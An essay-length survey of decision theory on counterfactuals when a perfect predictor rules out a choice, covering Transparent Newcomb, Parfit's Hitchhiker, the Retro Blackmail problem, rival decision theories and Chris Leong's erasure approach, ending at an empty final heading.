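# Counterfactuals When a Perfect Predictor Has Ruled Out a Choice

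## How a perfect prediction can make an option impossible

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires. The usual method is to list the options, work out what would happen under each, and pick the one with the best result. Since the agent will take only one option, the method relies on counterfactuals, which are hypothetical situations that differ from the actual one, in this case in what the agent chooses. This usually causes no trouble. A cyclist who turned left can ask what would have happened if she had turned right, because the description of the junction is consistent with either turn.

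Some decision problems feature a perfect predictor, meaning one that is never wrong about the choices it predicts. The predictor forecasts your choice and acts on the forecast, and you see what it did before you choose. In a small family of these problems, what you see already implies what you will do. The other option is still listed with a payoff, but nobody could take it without making the description of the problem false.

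Perfect predictors are an idealisation. According to *Perfect Predictor*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, an online research forum, people generally consider them physically impossible, and some conclude that they have no bearing on real decisions. The entry also describes a more realistic case, in which the agent is a computer program and the predictor (called Omega in much of this literature) has the program's source code and future input. A machine fault or a hacker could still make the prediction wrong, but it is close enough to perfect for the idealisation to be useful.

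### Newcomb's problem, opaque and transparent

This family of problems goes back to a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in a 1969 essay. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) restates it. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either nothing or $1 million. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already predicted your choice. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted you would one-box, and nothing otherwise.

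People who take only the opaque box nearly always get $1 million, while people who take both boxes nearly always get $1,000, which looks like a good reason to take one. But the predictor has already made its prediction, and the million is either in the opaque box or not. In both cases, the two boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses the Transparent Newcomb Problem, a variant it credits to Gary Drescher (2006). You can see into both boxes before you choose. Box A contains $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in Box B if and only if it predicts that you would leave Box A behind on seeing that both boxes are full. What you would do if Box B were empty doesn't affect the prediction. Suppose you see the million. Taking only Box B gets you $1,000,000, and taking both boxes appears to get you $1,001,000.

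Yudkowsky and Soares give their predictor an accuracy of 99%. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* also allows for mistakes, because a predictor that could not err would introduce "a new and distracting problem of conditioning on a visible impossibility". Chris Leong's forum posts, which make up much of the writing on perfect predictors, focus on that problem.

### Parfit's Hitchhiker

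*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* by Leong uses the example of Parfit's Hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver will take you to town only if she expects you to pay her once you are there. She has no way to make you pay. In Leong's version, she is a perfect predictor, and you lose 1,000,000 units of utility if you stay in the desert and 50 if you pay in town.

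A hitchhiker who stays in the desert ends with −1,000,000, and one who reaches town and pays ends with −50. One who reached town and kept the money would end with 0, the best of the three totals, but nobody ever gets it if the driver predicts perfectly. Leong remarks that the forum Less Wrong had reached a consensus that you should pay, even though the problem is surprisingly hard to define formally.

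Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver is exactly equivalent to one-boxing in the transparent problem. In both, someone gives a benefit worth about a million only to people who will later give up a much smaller sum, even though they will already have the benefit. Arbital reports no decision theory that treats the two problems differently. Many people nonetheless want to pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect the framing is responsible, because the vivid image is death in the desert in one story and abandoned cash in the other, and because cheating someone who saved your life seems morally wrong in a way that outwitting a predictor doesn't.

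### Four statements that cannot all be true

The conflict is easiest to see with the assumptions written out separately.

| Statement | Transparent Newcomb | Parfit's Hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | You see $1,000,000 in Box B. | You are in town. |
| Rule | The predictor fills Box B only if it predicts that you will take Box B alone on seeing it full. | The driver takes you to town only if she predicts that you will pay there. |
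| Accuracy | The prediction is right. | The prediction is right. |
| Choice | You take both boxes. | You keep your money. |

For the boxes, the argument runs as follows.

1. Box B is full, and you see that it is full. (Observation)
2. The predictor fills Box B only if it predicts that you will take Box B alone on seeing it full. (Rule)
3. So the predictor predicted that you would take Box B alone on seeing it full. (From 1 and 2)
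4. If you see a full Box B, you do what the predictor predicted you would do on seeing it. (Accuracy)
5. So you take Box B alone. (From 1, 3 and 4)
6. You take both boxes. (Choice)

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other. The derivation uses only the "only if" half of the filling rule, not the half that guarantees that one-boxers find their million. It also doesn't depend on causation, free will or the size of the sums. A two-boxer in front of a full box would be just as impossible if the box held ten dollars instead of a million.

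Any three of the four statements are consistent. Without Choice, you take Box B alone and collect the million. Without Accuracy, the predictor was wrong and you leave with $1,001,000. Without the Rule, the predictor may have filled the box for everybody, knowing that you would take both. Without Observation, Box B is empty because the predictor foresaw that you would take both boxes, and you get $1,000. The statements conflict only when all four are combined, so logic alone gives no reason to reject one rather than another.

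The opaque problem has the Rule and Accuracy but no Observation, so both acts remain possible. A perfect predictor rules out only two combinations: taking both boxes and finding the million, and taking one box and finding nothing. You can still one-box and get $1,000,000 or two-box and get $1,000, so you can compare the two acts in the ordinary way. Seeing the million would rule out two-boxing itself.

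A full Box B is still possible for one-boxers, who see one every time. In *A Short Note on UDT*, Leong calls such a situation conditionally consistent, meaning that some agents could be in it and others could not, depending on how they would act in it. He calls agents who could be in the situation compatible with it, and the rest incompatible. A hitchhiker who always pays is compatible with arriving in town and incompatible with staying in the desert, and the reverse is true of a hitchhiker who never pays.

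### Why the question has no answer as it stands

Classical logic supports the intuitive answer, that a person who never pays would not pay in town either, but it supports every other answer equally well. This is because a contradiction implies any statement, which is known as the principle of explosion. Suppose that "he pays" and "he does not pay" are both true. From "he pays" it follows that either he pays or the town has a harbour, since an either-or statement is true whenever one of its parts is. But he does not pay, so the town has a harbour. The same argument would prove any other statement.

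Suppose a hitchhiker who never pays in town has been driven there by someone who predicts perfectly and only drives people she predicts will pay. He is in town, so she predicted that he would pay, and since she is never wrong, he pays. But he never pays, so he also doesn't pay. Any answer about what he would do in town can be proved from this contradiction, including that he keeps his money and ends with 0, that he pays and ends with −50, or that he ends with five million. These payoffs therefore can't be used to compare refusing with paying.

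In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Leong argues that all contradictory situations seem to be the same one, since everything is true in a contradictory situation. It is then hard to see what a non-payer could mean by "I commit to not paying in town". The commitment is about a place where he cannot be, and nothing distinguishes it from a commitment about any other such place.

The same difficulty affects the statement of the problem. Before deciding whether to stop for each person she meets in the desert, the driver must predict what that person would do if she dropped them in town. This is clear enough for a payer, but for a non-payer it is again the unanswerable question, so the description gives no ground for calling "he would refuse" the right prediction and "he would pay" the wrong one. Yet the Rule keeps him out of town only if "he would refuse" is the right prediction. The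 Alignment Forum entry identifies the same difficulty, that it is unclear what the driver is predicting.

"No passenger ever proves her wrong" is too weak a standard for calling the driver perfect. It gives the right result for the non-payer. If she predicted payment, she would take him to town, where he would refuse, so she has to predict refusal. But a driver who predicts refusal every time and leaves everyone in the desert, including reliable payers, would also meet the standard, because none of her predictions is ever tested.

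The predictor's record in Arbital's version has a similar gap. Everyone who saw a full Box B took it alone. Some people who saw an empty one were indignant. According to the entry, they were probably wrong about what they would have done if it had been full, given the predictor's accuracy in the cases anyone could check. That inference is fair if the predictor is fallible, since an indignant two-boxer could have found a full box. If the predictor is perfect, we need to explain what the untested predictions are about before calling them accurate.

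### Four decision theories

Four theories recur in the discussion.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Your act cannot change what is already in the boxes, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes in either version of Newcomb's problem. A follower of CDT also keeps the money once in town.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected outcome, conditional on your performing it. A follower of EDT takes one box when Box B is opaque, because one-boxing is evidence that the million is inside. If the million is visible, they take both boxes, because their choice gives no further evidence about what Box B contains.

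Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs, including inside a predictor. An agent following FDT leaves the $1,000 behind even when it can see the million in Box B, reasoning that if its procedure led to two-boxing, the predictor would have foreseen this and left Box B empty.

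A policy assigns an action to every input you might receive. A follower of updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses the policy they judge best before observing anything, then sticks to it. By that standard, the best policy is to take only Box B when you see that it is full, so a follower of UDT also one-boxes.

These verdicts on the transparent problem come from versions in which the predictor can err, and a perfect predictor unsettles them to different degrees. The formal rule for EDT in Yudkowsky and Soares skips any act that has probability zero. Two-boxing in front of a full box now has probability zero, so an agent following EDT no longer considers the act that EDT recommends when the predictor can err. Under CDT the comparison is still $1,001,000 for two-boxing against $1,000,000 for one-boxing, but it holds the box full while the act varies, and a perfect predictor rules out two-boxing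 with a full box.

A follower of FDT has to reason from a logically impossible supposition. If a decision procedure yields one-boxing on a certain input, it cannot yield two-boxing on that input, just as 6288 + 1048 cannot equal anything other than 7336. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason with counterpossibles, and they consider this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

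### Ways of asking anyway

One reaction is that you have nothing left to decide once you see the million, since only one act fits the description. Leong first proposed erasing the observation. The comparison then no longer assumes that Box B is full, so there is a possible situation for two-boxers to be in. He later broadened this to relaxing, which means deleting or weakening any one of the conflicting assumptions so that every option becomes possible. If the predictor has a small chance of error, a two-boxer in front of a full box is rare instead of impossible. Others suggest that the chooser who sees the million may exist only in a simulation that the predictor runs to find out what the real chooser would do. In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Leong replaces the impossible situation with an input and asks what a hitchhiker who never pays would do on receiving data that represent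 being in town. One can also keep all four statements and reason with the contradiction, using a restricted logic in which a contradiction doesn't prove everything.

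## Whether any decision is left to make

Anyone who sees the million in Box B will take only that box, so it can seem pointless to ask what they should do. Leong calls this the Triviality Perspective in *Reference Post*, a short forum post from 2020. He calls a decision problem trivial if the agent has only one option. The natural answer to "What should the agent do?" is then "the only thing they can do", which in the transparent problem is to take one box. Leong finds this answer too boring to teach us much about decision theory.

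This reasoning is boring because it ignores the payoffs. Suppose Box B held an electric shock instead of a million, and the predictor put it there only for people who would take it anyway. Anyone who saw the shock would take it, and by the same reasoning, they should.

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong writes that it doesn't strictly make sense to ask what you should do once you see the million, so we have to ask something slightly different. He asks, roughly, whether somebody outside the problem would judge that the agent chose well. That person isn't looking at a full box, so they can compare one-boxers with two-boxers, each in the circumstances they would actually face.

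A commenter on the post objects that agents have to judge for themselves, and that this is central to what is confusing about decisions. The commenter also denies that an act becomes meaningless when it conflicts with what you know. We can describe a decision procedure that takes both boxes on seeing the million, and the consequence of having that procedure is that you never see the million. Leong answers that if we allow inconsistent acts, we have no criterion for which acts count as options. The commenter thinks listing the options is easy, because a program considers whatever outputs its code tells it to consider, and that the hard part is working out what would follow from the acts it knows it won't take.

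Another of Leong's commenters rejects the idea that deciding changes anything. On this view, you only discover which possible world you live in. If the driver predicts perfectly, Parfit's hitchhiker finds out whether he is the sort of person who tries to trick the driver and dies, or the sort who pays and lives. We can list the possible worlds and see which are better without using counterfactuals.

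Leong agrees with part of this, and prefers to say that people implement decisions rather than make them. But he points out that the list is hard to draw up until we know what the driver predicts about a non-payer. Another problem is that the list helps only in the desert, where it has two entries and paying is clearly the better one to discover. In town it has one entry, so the hitchhiker can't learn from it whether to pay.

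### Newcomb's problem as an illusion

Peter Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, rejects even the opaque problem. He draws on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who eventually decided that Newcomb problems were not real decision problems and compared them to Escher's staircase, which climbs in a loop back to its start. Slezak thinks philosophers have wasted decades looking for a plausible causal explanation for the predictor's success, when the link between choice and box is impossible science fiction. He favours a "no-box" view, on which neither choice is right because the problem is incoherent.

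Slezak combines the premise that you choose the opposite of whatever the predictor predicts with the premise that the predictor predicts whatever you choose. Together, they imply that you choose the opposite of whatever you choose. He compares this to the Liar paradox, which arises from sentences such as "This sentence is false."

But the first statement is true only of someone set on defying the predictor, and nothing in Newcomb's problem requires you to be set on that. When Box B is opaque, you couldn't reliably defy the predictor, because you can't see what it predicted. The argument fits the transparent problem better, since you can tell the prediction from seeing that Box B is full, and taking both boxes would defy it.

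Even there, the result depends on the filling rule. Suppose the predictor fills Box B exactly when you will in fact take it alone, and you are set on taking both boxes if Box B is full and only Box B if it is empty. Then the predictor can't follow its rule, because either choice it makes leads you to do the opposite of what the rule requires. But in the version used here, the predictor considers only what you would do on seeing a full box. It foresees that you would take both and leaves Box B empty, so you take only Box B and get nothing. This outcome is consistent, so Slezak's argument doesn't show that the transparent problem as a whole is incoherent.

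Slezak also proposes a laboratory version of the problem. Electrical activity in the brain begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding, so a computer could detect it and fill or empty the opaque box before the subject knows what she has chosen. This proposal is hard to reconcile with his claim that the problem rests on impossible features. It also wouldn't work with a transparent box, because a subject who saw the money arrive could still change her mind.

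Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, take a milder view. They agree that Newcomb cases can't test which decision theory is correct, because one-boxers and two-boxers each have good reasons only by their own standards. They think such cases show that a rational choice can look absurd, since the two-boxer misses a fortune and the one-boxer leaves free money behind. But they hold that you still have a choice to make, and that it may be rational.

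### Whether you can choose what you can predict

Isaac Levi has a different reason for thinking that you may have nothing to decide, and it doesn't depend on the predictor being strange. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi defends a weak thesis and a strong one. The weak thesis is that if you are choosing among several acts, you must regard each as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing you are certain of rules it out. If you see the million and are certain of the Rule and Accuracy, you are certain that you will take one box. Two-boxing is then not a serious possibility, so you aren't choosing between one-boxing and two-boxing.

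Levi sees nothing incoherent in a person having only one option. But he thinks principles of rational choice serve to narrow the available acts down to the acceptable ones, so they have no use when only one act is available.

The strong thesis is that you shouldn't assign any probability to the acts you are choosing among. Levi argues for it using bets. Suppose a diner can order red or white wine and prefers red. Someone offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she orders red. At any price below $10, she comes out ahead by buying the ticket and then ordering red. If the price she would pay measures her confidence, she must be certain that she will order red, and by the weak thesis white was never an option. The same would hold for any choice between a better act and a worse one, so principles of rational choice would never exclude anything. Levi concludes that she shouldn't use such a probability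 while she is deciding.

Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, replies that a diner who is still deciding is uncertain about what she will order, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. She can surely judge that red wine is more likely than red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than a shot of petrol. If Levi were right, a probability she held in the afternoon would vanish when she began to deliberate and come back once she had decided, without any new evidence at either point.

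Hájek adds that the gap would spread to other beliefs. Suppose he is deciding whether to holiday in Italy or Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. On the strong thesis, he can't assign a probability to her worrying. A perfect predictor creates the same kind of link. In the opaque problem, you are sure that Box B is full if and only if you will take it alone, so while you deliberate, you couldn't assign a probability to the million being there.

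These are good reasons to doubt the strong thesis, but they mostly concern people who are unsure what they will do. A person who sees the million already knows what they will do, and the weak thesis is enough to remove two-boxing from their options. To answer Levi here, you would have to show that people can choose between two acts while already knowing which one they will perform.

*Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova's reply to Hájek, describes the disputed thesis as a claim about evidence, namely that it isn't rational to take account of predictions of your own act while you deliberate. On this reading, you could still have both options in front of the full box, but only if you ignore what the million implies about you.

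*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) makes the related claim that if an agent is free to choose, it won't always be possible to predict what she will do, even with full information about her and her situation, and even if she doesn't choose at random. The defiant agent seems to be an example, at least when the predictor has to show her its prediction of what she will actually do. This would be a reason to doubt Accuracy for some agents, but not to doubt their freedom to choose.

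### The argument from determinism

If conflicting with the facts is enough to rule out an option, the problem isn't limited to perfect predictors. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment. The procedure will select exactly one action, so it is unclear which other actions it "could have" taken. More generally, Leong writes in *Reference Post* that any problem with a perfectly defined universe and a perfectly defined agent is trivial.

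The description of the junction was consistent with the cyclist turning either way, but it left out almost everything about her. If determinism is true, only one turn is consistent with the laws of nature and the exact state of her brain and surroundings a minute earlier.

1. In a deterministic world, a complete description of an agent and her surroundings excludes every act but one.
2. If an act is not an option whenever the facts exclude it, nobody in such a world ever has more than one option.
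3. But people in such a world do have more than one option in ordinary decisions.
4. So an act can be an option even though the facts exclude it.

A fatalist would reject the third step. Leong gives the example of a student with a crucial exam in a week, who reasons that the result was settled at the start of time and goes to the beach. Only one thing will happen, but to decide whether to study, the student has to compare what would happen if they studied with what would happen if they didn't. Instead, they have assumed the same result in both cases. Leong advises keeping the two perspectives separate, using the first to describe what occurs and the second to assess decisions.

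The argument is strong against anyone who thinks two-boxing isn't an option simply because it contradicts the description. By that standard, the cyclist has no options either, and a follower of EDT with a complete description couldn't evaluate the turn she doesn't take, because EDT assigns no value to acts with probability zero.

This argument is weaker against Levi, who holds that whether an agent has a choice depends on what she is certain of. The cyclist doesn't know the state of her own brain and couldn't calculate her turn from it if she did, so both turns are serious possibilities for her. When you are in front of a full Box B, you know enough to work out your own act in a few steps. Levi can therefore say that the cyclist has a choice and you don't.

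People often know what they are going to do, and this doesn't always seem to rule out a choice. Leong notes that if you know an agent maximises utility, you know exactly what it will do unless two options tie. An agent that knows it maximises utility can work out that it will take a $10 note over a $5 note, and it would be odd to conclude that it had no choice. But it knows this only because it has compared the notes. When you see the million, you can work out what you will do without comparing anything. I don't think determinism settles whether you still have a choice when you know what you will do in that way.

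### Striking out impossible options

If options you know to be impossible should be dropped, a natural rule is to strike out every act that contradicts what you know and choose the best of the rest. A hitchhiker already in town strikes out keeping his money, which leaves only paying. Under the same rule, you take one box when you see the million. So far the rule gives the same answers as FDT and UDT.

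It goes wrong in the Retro Blackmail problem, which Soares and Fallenstein describe. A wealthy AI system faces an honest researcher who has a copy of its original source code. The researcher can deploy a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays the researcher $100 million to deactivate it. The risk-averse researcher deploys the virus only if confident that the system will pay. The system knows all this and can modify itself after the researcher obtains the code but before they decide whether to deploy the virus. The researcher takes this into account.

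Soares and Fallenstein make the researcher a perfect predictor in a simpler version of the problem. The researcher makes the demand only if the system will pay, and is never wrong, so if the demand arrives, the system will pay. Refusing contradicts the system's information, so the rule excludes it, and paying $100 million is the best remaining option.

A system that would refuse never receives the demand and loses nothing. The researcher never deploys the virus against a system that would let it run, so the $150 million loss that makes refusal seem dangerous never happens.

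| Problem | Act struck out | Result for agents who follow the rule | Result for agents who would do what it strikes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's Hitchhiker | Keeping the money | −50 | −1,000,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb | Taking both boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Retro Blackmail | Refusing to pay | −$100 million | $0 |

In all three problems, an agent that follows the rule does what the predictor was looking for. That works well when the predictor rewards the act, as the driver does, and badly when the predictor exploits it. The rule can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't include a comparison with an agent that would act differently.

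The commenter on *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* has a simpler example. A perfect predictor cooks you a dinner chosen from the dishes it predicts you will eat. If it serves you something you dislike, you know you will eat it, so the rule excludes refusing. But you would do better to be someone who refuses food they dislike, because the predictor would then never serve it to you.

Some philosophers would pay the blackmailer anyway. Wolfgang Schwarz imagines that you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and writes, "Of course you should pay!" But his reason is that refusing would ruin you, which treats refusal as something you could do. A follower of the strike-out rule can't give that reason. They pay because refusing is impossible, and would pay even if paying were worse than what the blackmailer threatened.

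Yudkowsky and Soares still treat refusal as an option. In their own blackmail example, an agent following FDT has received a letter demanding $1,000 and considers what would happen if her decision procedure led her to refuse. The blackmailer would have foreseen the refusal, so the agent imagines a world in which the letter never came. She compares losing $1,000 with never being blackmailed, and refuses.

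The strike-out rule looks even odder when the agent can modify itself. Before any demand arrives, the AI system in Retro Blackmail can commit to refusing or remain an agent that would pay. Both options are consistent with what it knows, so the rule strikes out neither. Committing is better because the researcher will foresee it and make no demand.

A system that follows CDT disagrees, because the researcher's prediction rests on the original code, which the system's present choice can't affect. If it is sure the researcher will expect payment, it would rather stay able to pay $100 million than lose $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might give up $49 million to avoid the modification.

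A follower of the strike-out rule would make the commitment if it had the chance. If it missed the chance and the demand arrived, it would pay. Yet it already knew about the virus and the sums involved, and it has learned from the demand only that it is going to pay.

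## Erasing the observation

Leong's erasure approach, set out in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (January 2019), returns to the comparison the agents that the strike-out rule excludes. You set aside the fact that Box B is full, work out which agents and worlds are then possible, and see which agents do best. The approach depends on a distinction between two kinds of counterfactual.

### Two ways of imagining a different act

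Suppose you take only Box B in the opaque problem and wonder what would have happened if you had taken both boxes. You could keep everything before the choice the same and change only the act. In that case, you have always been a one-boxer and the predictor has filled Box B accordingly, but you suddenly take both boxes. Leong calls this a decision counterfactual and regards it as the kind CDT uses. His example is someone who defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the decision counterfactual, until the moment of decision she is the kind of person who defects, and then she cooperates as if by magic.

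You could instead imagine that you were a two-boxer all along. Your past would then be different, as would everything that depends on it, including the prediction. This is a raw counterfactual, an alternative world model that is consistent throughout, including the agent's past and nature. Leong constructs one by altering parts of a causal model of the actual world.

The two methods give different payoffs. In the decision counterfactual, Box B is still full and you get $1,001,000. In the raw counterfactual, the predictor foresaw that you would take both boxes, so you get $1,000.

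Leong thinks raw counterfactuals are more basic, because an inconsistent world could never have been the actual one. He sees decision counterfactuals as a useful shortcut. To imagine the cyclist turning right in a fully consistent world, we would have to change her brain state a moment earlier, then whatever caused that state, and so on into the past. This is a lot of work, and the earlier changes usually don't affect anything else at the junction, so we may as well imagine a sudden change. The shortcut fails if something that affects the payoff also depends on the kind of person making the choice, as the prediction does.

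FDT comes closer to what Leong wants, since it changes the output of your decision procedure inside the predictor as well. But it still requires supposing that the procedure yields something it doesn't. Leong would replace the procedure everywhere with a different one that does yield two-boxing. The replacement should resemble the original, though he doesn't say in what respects.

Leong argues in *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*, a 2021 post, that we construct counterfactuals ourselves and are free to give them a different past, even though a present choice can't change the real one. Causes still come before their effects in the imagined world. For example, if we imagine that you are a two-boxer, the predictor notices this and then leaves Box B empty.

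A drawback of raw counterfactuals is that they change the past if the laws of nature are deterministic, whereas decision counterfactuals break those laws. This reflects a more general problem. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, considers two claims about a deterministic world. If you had chosen differently, the laws of nature would not have been violated, and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Both claims seem true if we hold fixed whatever your choice doesn't cause, but standard theories of counterfactuals have to reject at least one.

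A defender of CDT could therefore say that a small miracle at the moment of choice is no stranger than a new history of the universe. This defence is reasonable in the cyclist's case, but with a perfect predictor the miracle would also make the prediction wrong, which by stipulation never happens.

### The procedure

In the opaque problem, one-boxing and two-boxing each have a raw counterfactual, so Leong compares them without erasing anything. In the transparent problem, once you have seen the million, only one-boxing has a raw counterfactual that fits what you know. Leong therefore judges the choice as if you knew less than you do, using a four-step procedure.

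1. Forget which decision you will make, along with any facts about yourself that imply it.
2. Forget every observation that reveals the decision.
3. List the agents and worlds that are consistent with what you still know.
4. Compare the payoffs, and endorse the decision of the agents who do best.

Nobody has to lose a memory, since Leong allows you to pretend to forget.

In Transparent Newcomb, you forget that you will one-box and that Box B is full, but you keep the Rule and Accuracy. Leong finds that one-boxers see a full Box B and get $1,000,000, while two-boxers see an empty Box B and get $1,000. He endorses one-boxing because it pays more.

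He also changes which agents are compared. The original question was about an agent who sees the million, but the comparison includes everyone who is there at the end, whatever they saw. Without this change, the comparison would again exclude two-boxers, because none of them sees a full box.

The procedure also works for Parfit's Hitchhiker, although Leong's post doesn't discuss that case. A hitchhiker in town forgets that he is there and that he will pay, but he keeps the Rule and Accuracy. The list therefore contains payers, who end with −50, and non-payers, who end with −1,000,000, so paying is better.

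To place the non-payer in the desert, we also need to know what the driver predicts about him, and erasing the observation doesn't determine that. Leong notices the same problem with two-boxers. He borrows a solution from *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, in which the predictor works out how the agent would respond to an input that represents the full box.

### The one-boxer who gets nothing

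Leong says that the reward in Transparent Newcomb depends only on whether you ultimately take one box or two. This overlooks the defiant agent, which would take both boxes if it saw that Box B was full but takes only Box B when it is empty. This agent finds Box B empty, so it takes one box and gets nothing.

| What you see in Box B | What you take | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | Box B alone | $1,000,000 |
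| Nothing | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Nothing | Box B alone | $0 |

One-boxing therefore pays either $1,000,000 or $0. You could instead compare average payoffs. If a fraction *p* of one-boxers find the million, one-boxers get $1,000,000 × *p* on average, which is more than $1,000 if *p* is above 0.001. Almost any guess at *p* would favour one-boxing, but the procedure gives you no way to work out what *p* is.

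We can sort people more simply by what they would do on seeing a full box. Those who would take only Box B get $1,000,000. Those who would take both get at most $1,000, whatever they do when Box B is empty. One-boxing in front of a full box is still the better choice, but we are now comparing how agents would respond to a full box, and some of them never see one.

In his November 2019 post *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, Leong allows for this person by saying that someone facing an empty box can consistently take one box or two. His earlier claim would be correct if the predictor filled Box B exactly when you would actually take it alone, because an empty box would then mean you were going to take both. This problem doesn't arise in Parfit's Hitchhiker, because a person left in the desert has no choice to make.

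### How much to forget about yourself

Leong gives an example in which you can forget too much, by adding a second stage to Transparent Newcomb. One-boxers then choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while two-boxers choose between nothing and $10 million. Anyone sensible would take the larger sum, so it seems better to start by two-boxing.

The procedure has trouble reaching this conclusion. If you know that you maximise utility, you can work out that you will two-box, so you have to forget that you maximise utility. But then you no longer know that you would accept the $10 million, and the list of possible agents includes two-boxers who turn it down. Leaving aside agents who one-box when the box is empty, there are four possible totals.

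| First choice | Second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Box B alone | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Box B alone | $2,000 | $1,002,000 |
| Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | $10 million | $10,001,000 |

Two-boxing now has no definite payoff. Its average payoff would depend on what share of two-boxers you imagine accepting the $10 million. If fewer than one in ten accepted, one-boxing would have the higher average, but that is irrelevant to someone who would certainly accept. If you remember that you maximise utility, you know what you would do at the second stage, but you also know what you will do at the first, so you again have only one option.

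Leong's solution is to treat the three decisions as one and compare policies. A policy specifies whether to one-box, and which sum to take after one-boxing and after two-boxing. Each policy has a definite payoff, so you can still compare them after forgetting that you maximise utility. The best policy is to two-box and then take the $10 million. Nobody who follows it sees a full Box B, so in this version seeing the million would mean that you aren't following the best policy.

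Comparing policies makes the approach look a lot like UDT, and a commenter on *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* asks how they differ. Leong answers that UDT has to be given the links between choices, such as the link between your choice and the predictor's calculation of it. He is trying to explain how we work out those links, and he expects any solution to fit into UDT.

Forgetting how you decide is also risky if the payoff depends on it. Leong imagines an agent that always picks the first option in alphabetical order, and a problem that rewards this kind of agent and punishes every other kind. Forgetting how you decide would then mean forgetting the only thing that determines your payoff. He first suggests using the method only for problems in which the reward depends on what you do or what a predictor expects you to do.

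Leong then finds this too strict. Suppose the reward for a computer program depends on whether it outputs A or B and on whether it runs for a short or a long time. A program could work out which of the four combinations earns the highest reward, then either answer immediately or wait before answering. Leong counts this as a roughly fair problem, because a program can win whichever combination is best. But a program built for many different problems needs more code, and the extra code might make it too slow to count as running for a short time.

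### Ignoring what you can see

The obvious objection is that you did see the million, so you have no clear reason to care what would be best if you hadn't. Ignoring evidence usually leads to worse decisions. For example, if you see that it is raining but decide whether to take an umbrella as if you hadn't looked, you will sometimes get wet.

Rain, however, falls on people whether or not they would use an umbrella, while the million appears only to people who won't treat seeing it as a reason to take both boxes. If the predictor is perfect, nobody leaves with $1,001,000, so a person who ignores the full box when deciding gives up nothing that anyone could have had. If the predictor were fallible, some people would leave with that sum, and ignoring the full box could cost $1,000.

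This answers the charge that erasing the observation wastes information. It doesn't show that someone looking at a full box has to care about people with empty ones. Leong takes that extra step when he widens the comparison to include everyone, whatever they saw.

Erasing the observation also won't persuade a follower of CDT, who would still take both boxes after forgetting that Box B was full, just as in the opaque problem. Forgetting only makes two-boxing possible. One-boxing does better because Leong compares raw counterfactuals, in which the prediction varies with the act. A follower of CDT has independent reasons to reject that comparison.

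The commenter on *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* who insists that agents must judge for themselves also complains that Leong seems to treat erasing as a tool only for decision theorists. A related point in another comment is that if theorists must decide case by case what to forget, they are using an outside view that the agent lacks.

Leong says he would be pleased even if the method only worked by hand, because it might explain what our intuitions about such cases have in common, and would at least make our assumptions explicit so that people could criticise them. This is a worthwhile aim, but it doesn't give the person in front of the boxes a procedure they can use themselves.

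### Choosing what to forget

In the second step, you forget the observation that reveals your decision. But you could also make two-boxing possible by forgetting the Rule or Accuracy instead, and the answer depends on which of the three you forget.

| What you forget | Payoff for one-boxing on seeing the million | Payoff for two-boxing on seeing the million | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | $1,000,000 | At most $1,000, because people who would do this find Box B empty | One-boxing |
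| Rule | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Two-boxing |
| Accuracy | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Two-boxing |

Leong says it is natural to erase the knowledge that the box is full. The most serious problem with the approach is that he gives no rule for selecting this fact over the other two, so a two-boxer and a one-boxer can each erase whatever leads to the answer they already favour.

The first commenter raises the problem in general terms, saying that forgetting leaves so many details open that it hardly simplifies anything. Leong had claimed that a criterion for what to forget would by itself solve the problem of logical counterfactuals, which are suppositions that a calculation, such as a decision procedure, has a different result from its actual one. He concedes that this claim was slightly exaggerated, since he would also have to explain why raw counterfactuals matter. He still expects that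 to be easier than explaining why we should care what happens in contradictory situations.

Leong also replies that ethical theories based on duties or virtues leave many details open too, and that his own approach is at a very early stage. The comparison with ethics doesn't help him much. Without a criterion for what to erase, we can't use his approach to decide what to do in the transparent boxes problem, just as we couldn't use a theory of duties to decide whether to lie if it left open whether lying was wrong. Leong admits that he hasn't spent much time on how to decide what to forget, but he thinks it would be instructive even to find out that there is no good way to do it.

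### Whether it is still the same problem

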